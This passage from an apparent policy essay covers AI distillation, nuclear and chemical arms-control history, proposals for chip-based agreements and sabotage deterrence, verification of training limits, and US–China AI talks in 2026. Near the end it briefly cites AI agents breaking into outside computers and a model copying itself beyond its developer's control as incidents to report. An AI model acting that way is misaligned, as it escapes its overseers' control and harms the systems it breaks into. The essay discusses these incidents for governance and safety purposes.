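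The lag varies by skill. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, so there was no lag on that task. But Anthropic argued that the bypass had not reached the abilities that make Mythos special, so the comparison doesn't show how far behind Kimi is on those. A general ranking doesn't show this either, because a model can write code nearly as well as Mythos and still be much worse at combining several flaws into an attack. To plan a staged release, a developer would need to test open models on the dangerous skill itself and repeat the tests as new models appear.

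### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also shorten the lag by distillation. It writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model, saves the replies and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival never obtains the weights, but its model learns some of the skill shown in the replies.

When a rival questions a model in order to copy it, each question can look like ordinary use. Suppose the rival wants 10 million answers and each account can collect 1,000 a day. One account would need more than 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would need ten days. A developer looking at one of those accounts might see only a busy programmer. To detect the copying, it has to compare many accounts, which requires keeping records of what customers ask. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data to help it investigate jailbreaks. Such records could also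 help reveal copying, but keeping them reduces customers' privacy.

Distillation gives the government an argument for treating access as an export, since a foreign competitor with an account may eventually collect enough answers to reproduce part of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument legally unconvincing, because the export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. The argument is stronger as policy, but it supports limits on large-scale collection of answers better than a ban on every foreign user, because someone like the hospital engineer in Leeds does not ask 10 million questions.

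Model safeguards can help prevent copying as well as misuse. Fable 5's classifiers also check for attempts to copy the model through distillation, and pass those requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. Rivals who ask about cyberattacks also get Opus 4.8's answers, so they learn less about the most dangerous skills. The classifiers apply to American competitors and criminals too, and most foreign users can still use Fable 5 for other work.

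## Agreements that restrict access and control hazards together

The United States acted alone when it imposed its chip controls and issued the June order on Anthropic, and the chip controls do not require anyone to handle AI more safely. Rivals can also agree on limits that apply to both of them. An international body can own the dangerous technology, or the states that hold it can share its harmless uses with countries that accept inspectors. A leader can share knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stay out of a race. Or two rivals can keep denying each other technology while holding separate talks on safety.

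### An international owner for the dangerous activities

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of its science. Their report, published that March, is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

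The consultants rejected the obvious plan, which was to let each country run its own atomic plants, promise not to make bombs, and accept inspections. The same plant can produce material for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and few good engineers want to spend a career policing other people's work.

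The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself and leave the safe ones to nations.

| Activity | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium and thorium | The Authority |
| Making plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations |
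| Running small research reactors | Nations, under licence |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations, under licence |

This division would have made cheating easier to recognize. Any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, so nobody would have had to prove what it was for. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own territory would have gained no great advantage and would have alerted everyone else.

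The plan would have restricted the country that wrote it, since the United States would eventually have had to hand over its plants, knowledge and bombs. That makes it hazard control rather than denial. Its technical weakness was denaturing, which meant mixing bomb material with other isotopes (heavier or lighter forms of the same element) that make it hard to explode. This works for uranium, but the consultants were too hopeful about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium of the grade that power reactors produce.

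### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The version Baruch announced on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

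Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

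The order of the steps was a deeper obstacle to agreement than Baruch's attack on the veto, which people often blame. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and let foreigners survey its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even if both sides had acted in step, only the United States would have had scientists who knew from experience how to make a bomb. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme the previous August, and he had reason to expect that America's friends would outvote him on the Authority's board.

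A better negotiator would therefore probably have failed too. International ownership is easiest to arrange before any state has the technology, because no state has to give up a lead. With AI, private companies in two rival countries already own the largest data centres, and no physical process separates dangerous work from safe work as clearly as uranium enrichment does.

### Atoms for Peace and the inspection bargain

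By December 1953 the American monopoly was gone, and other countries were planning reactors. In a speech to the United Nations that month, later known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. In return, they promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes and accepted checks that they did so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took over much of the checking. This resembled the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had judged inadequate, in which nations owned the plants and inspectors checked them.

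India's nuclear test in 1974 showed the weakness of such agreements. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in the test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions.

Scholars disagree about how typical India was. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire the bomb. Such programmes attract attention from intelligence agencies, and a country that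 depends on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be true, since help may tempt a country to start building a weapon while dependence makes it riskier to finish.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the exchange to nearly every country. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

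Inspectors rely mainly on accounting: they measure what enters and leaves a plant, and treat 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb. This works well at a reactor, where they can count fuel rods, but poorly at a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel in liquid form. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals and visits, but an uncertainty this large supports the 1946 argument that some activities are too dangerous to leave to national governments, even under inspection.

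### How well the treaty has worked

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union broke up and sent the warheads on their territory to Russia.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing, had been running a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. They had missed it because they checked only what Iraq declared. A stronger agreement from 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. Members can also leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep the knowledge they have gained. North Korea joined,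 built up its nuclear industry, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian government, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The United States, Russia, Britain and France have cut their arsenals greatly since the 1980s, but China's has grown, and none of the five has committed to a date for disarming. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which gave a non-member much of the benefit that other countries had received in return for giving up nuclear weapons. The treaty's review conferences, held about every five years, ended without an agreed statement in 2015 and 2022.

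### Was the treaty a superpower cartel?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was mainly a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which agreed to restrain its own side. The usual view is that the treaty is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and that its main defect is inequality.

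An invented example shows what each superpower gained. A superpower loses 4 points, in aid, guarantees and quarrels, by keeping an ally from building the bomb. The ally's restraint is worth 1 point to the superpower itself and 6 to its rival, whom the ally's bombs would threaten. Acting alone would leave a superpower 3 points worse off, so it does nothing. If both act, each loses 4 points and gains 7, which leaves it 3 points better off. A treaty with inspections helps because each can then see whether the other is doing its part.

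The negotiations fit this account quite well. Moscow worried most about a West German bomb, and Washington gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet before the two could agree. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty. But Ireland had called for such a treaty in 1958, and many small countries had their own reasons for not wanting their neighbours to have the bomb. The superpowers' ability to press reluctant states does not explain why others were eager to join.

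If Coe and Vaynman are right, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends less on fairness than on whether the great powers still find it worth enforcing. The United States and China would not need to trust each other to make a similar deal to keep dangerous AI models from terrorists and from their own allies, but the deal would do nothing about AI accidents in either country.

### The chemical weapons treaty and the Australia Group

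The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, which avoids the inequality of the nuclear treaty. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, including those of the United States and Russia. The convention also bars members from selling the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, to give countries a reason to join.

In exchange, Article XI promises members free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and bars them from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention. This brought members into conflict with the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that began meeting in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients bought partly from Western firms. Countries in the group require export licences for chemicals and equipment on common lists, even for exports to members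 of the convention.

Iran and other developing countries argued that a country that had given up chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspectors should not need a private club's approval to buy chemicals. Australia had seemed to agree in August 1992, when it announced on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied, but the group kept its controls.

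Members of the group reply that signing the convention is weak evidence that a country will comply with it. Syria joined in 2013, and UN-backed investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Any member can demand a surprise inspection elsewhere, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Export controls can therefore be compatible with the promise of trade if they stop sales only to countries that cheat. But the convention never settled who decides whether a buyer is cheating. Each exporter judges for itself, and a refused buyer may reasonably suspect that the exporter is protecting its own chemical industry. India, long a critic of such groups, avoided the problem by joining the group in 2018. An agreement that offered AI chips to countries that comply would need to settle who judges compliance from the start,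 preferably by creating an inspectorate whose findings bind both seller and buyer.

### Paying a laggard to stay out

Stafford and Trager's model in *The IAEA Solution* generalizes the nuclear bargain. A laggard gives up one technology, and the leader shares others in exchange. Whether they can agree depends on the gap between them. A simplified version with invented figures shows why.

Say that the dangerous technology is worth 100 points to the laggard, that trying for it costs 10, and that the laggard has a chance q of getting it. Trying is then worth 100q − 10. The leader offers civilian knowledge worth 30. If the laggard could only take the offer or leave it, it would accept when

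30 ≥ 100q − 10, which means q ≤ 0.4.

But the laggard may accept the knowledge and then try anyway. Suppose the knowledge also raises its chance of success by 0.2, through capability spillover. If the leader hands everything over at once, the laggard gets 30 by keeping its word and 30 + 100(q + 0.2) − 10 = 40 + 100q by breaking it, so it always cheats. If the leader hands over half now and half after checking, cheating brings only half the knowledge and half the spillover:

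15 + 100(q + 0.1) − 10 = 15 + 100q.

The laggard then keeps its word if q is at most 0.15.

The leader also has to find the deal worthwhile. If it would lose 10 points by sharing and 200 if the laggard succeeded, it will share only if q, the laggard's chance of success, is at least 5%. In this example, both sides will accept the deal only when q is between 5% and 15%, because above 15% the laggard would rather try.

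The example helps explain why many countries agreed to forgo the bomb in exchange for reactors, but the Soviet Union would not have done so in 1946. For AI, it suggests looking for partners among countries with some talent and money but no frontier developer. China is probably too close behind the United States to accept restrictions in exchange for knowledge alone, and the spillover from civilian AI models would be hard to avoid.

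### Chips for Peace

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe adapted Eisenhower's idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Under his proposal, the United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to protect public safety, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and acting together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The third commitment would include export controls on chips, since the members control most of the supply chain.

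Under such an agreement, a country could get compute by accepting safety rules, as it once got a reactor by accepting inspectors. Present chip controls mostly do not serve this purpose. Exporters would have to follow the same rules, so an American company that broke them would violate the agreement just as a Malaysian one would. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also offered chips in exchange for security measures, but it set no safety standard for American developers.

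The United States would have to go first, but President Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Atoms for Peace also gave away a product that few recipients could build themselves, whereas free open-weight models already offer many countries much of what they want from AI. An AI agreement would have to offer compute, or better models than anyone publishes.

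The most important part of the plan is how it treats China. If China could join on the same terms as Japan, the export controls would give it a reason to accept inspection. If it could never join, however safe its AI became, the plan would still be a policy of denying China the technology, only with more generous terms for other countries. China would then have a strong reason to make those countries its own offer with fewer conditions.

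### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, combines keeping dangerous models from terrorists with deterrence between states and competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They assume that any great power would try to stop a rival from building it, because the rival might then dominate everyone or lose control of it.

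"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction. If one state races to build superintelligence, a rival can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each state knows this, so each should be deterred from trying. The paper recommends that states agree on what would provoke an attack, keep data centres away from cities, and allow enough transparency to prevent mistakes.

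This would restrict both countries and cover accidents as well as hostile use, so in principle it would control hazards through mutual denial. A state that builds up its own chips and models to stay competitive works against this, because its rival may think it is preparing to dash ahead.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter reliably. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state following the sabotage plan would have to strike first, based on what its spies think a rival's laboratory is about to achieve. It might not notice the decisive advance in time, especially if that advance were a better algorithm rather than a larger building. A rival could also spread the work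 over many sites and keep copies.

False alarms are as worrying as failures to detect a real dash. If each of two states has a 5% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is making a dash, there is a 64% chance of at least one mistake in ten years. Even at 1%, the chance is 18%. Defenders can answer that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage one another, so it is safer to discuss the rules openly. That is a good argument for agreeing on limits and ways to check them, but sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking an agreement, and states would still need to reach one.

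### Checking limits on AI training and research

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which gives inspectors something to look for. Yonadav Shavit proposed an inspection method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the log, and rerun small pieces of the training to check whether the log was accurate.

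Random checks can be quite efficient. If a country declares a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used. Random checks can't detect chips that the country never declared, so inspectors also have to track chips from the factory and look for hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several methods, including monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

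Research is much harder to check than training. If the forbidden project used 100 chips instead of 10,000, examining 300 chips would find it only 3% of the time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would limit both research and training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. But in a month they could perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations, enough for many small experiments with new methods.

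The draft would therefore also forbid certain kinds of research and have inspectors interview scientists and encourage them to report violations. Relying on scientists in this way might work in a laboratory with hundreds of staff, some of whom will object or change jobs, but it is much less likely to work with a team of ten that a security service has selected for loyalty. AI agents that do research could also leave inspectors with fewer people to interview. Limits on research would require officials to define which ideas are forbidden, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

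Inspection is also risky for states that comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to help an attacker. For example, an inspector who maps China's data centres to verify a limit on AI training also collects information that a rival could use to sabotage them.

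Chip controls affect all of these proposals. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia chips, inspectors can start from the sales records of a few companies. If the controls push China towards its own chips, outsiders will have no such records, and the United States will have less to offer in exchange for inspection.

### Separate tracks for denial and safety

Two rivals that cannot agree on any of these bargains may still keep safety talks going while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for decades. They set up a hotline in 1963, signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, and signed another on incidents between their ships in 1972, while CoCom kept Western computers out of the Soviet bloc. None of these agreements required either side to give up a technology or end an embargo.

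*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends the same for AI. Xiao, the deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The most important came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

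The choice of delegates reflected different ideas of what the talks were for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds that China treated them as a pillar of the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw a specialized channel for managing risk. Only the American view implies that the talks should be kept separate from the rest of the relationship. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

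### The agreements of May and September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on gov.cn. They set out the details at their next summit, in Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

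Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, explained what he wanted in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

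### Chip controls on the 16th, a summit on the 19th

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper linked to the Chinese state. The article quoted an expert who said the United States needed to take concrete steps to repair the damage.

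Xi nevertheless met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, for about an hour. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention chips or the incident channel.

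The Americans announced more. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details and that this was a new position for him, since he had insisted that regulation would help China win. The same day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

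| Subject | American officials | Chinese accounts | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Will exchange testing methods and ways to keep humans in command | Both sides should communicate and coordinate more on AI risks | Who takes part, and what each will disclose |
| Incident channel | A direct way to report serious incidents | Agreed in September | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
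| Military AI | Humans must take part in decisions | AI must always remain under human control | Which decisions, how much human involvement, who checks |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says he and Xi will create them | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting | Content, date and application |

Bessent's statements leave the military understanding unclear. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone's choice of which truck to hit is a military decision but not a major operation. A person would have to approve that choice under the first version, but under the second an officer could approve the campaign and leave every target to the machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone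 would monitor compliance.

### What the incident channel still needs

In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that, as of 17 November, nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

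The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement was more specific. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of any unidentified objects on its missile warning systems that could lead to war. A similar agreement on AI could list events such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control or an agent breaking into foreign computers.

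A government can also warn another government only about accidents it knows of. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital in Guangzhou instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed and told the US government. A warning channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report accidents quickly. It also depends on trust that a warning is not an admission of guilt, since Chinese officials would first ask whether the break-in was deliberate.

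### Did the two tracks stay apart?

The November events offer some support for keeping the tracks separate. China protested against the chip rule but did not cancel the summit, and military talks on unsafe encounters went ahead in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

But it was an easy test, because neither side gave up anything it might have withheld over the chip dispute. There were also no official talks on AI before the chip controls of October 2022, so talks held under the controls can't be compared with earlier ones. The talks might have achieved little because of the controls, because Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails, or because both governments prefer to stay vague.

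The safety talks and the chip controls are also less separate than Bessent suggested. His department helped direct and write the chip rule, so the official who leads the American side of the safety talks also helped tighten restrictions on access. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommend the talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese experts who read this have good reason to say little about how their country tests its models. Brookings lists the relation between the dialogue and the chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

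The tone has stayed friendly since. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that the two militaries are making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

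Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. If the two governments bargain over export controls to extend the truce, they will find it harder to keep chips out of the safety talks.
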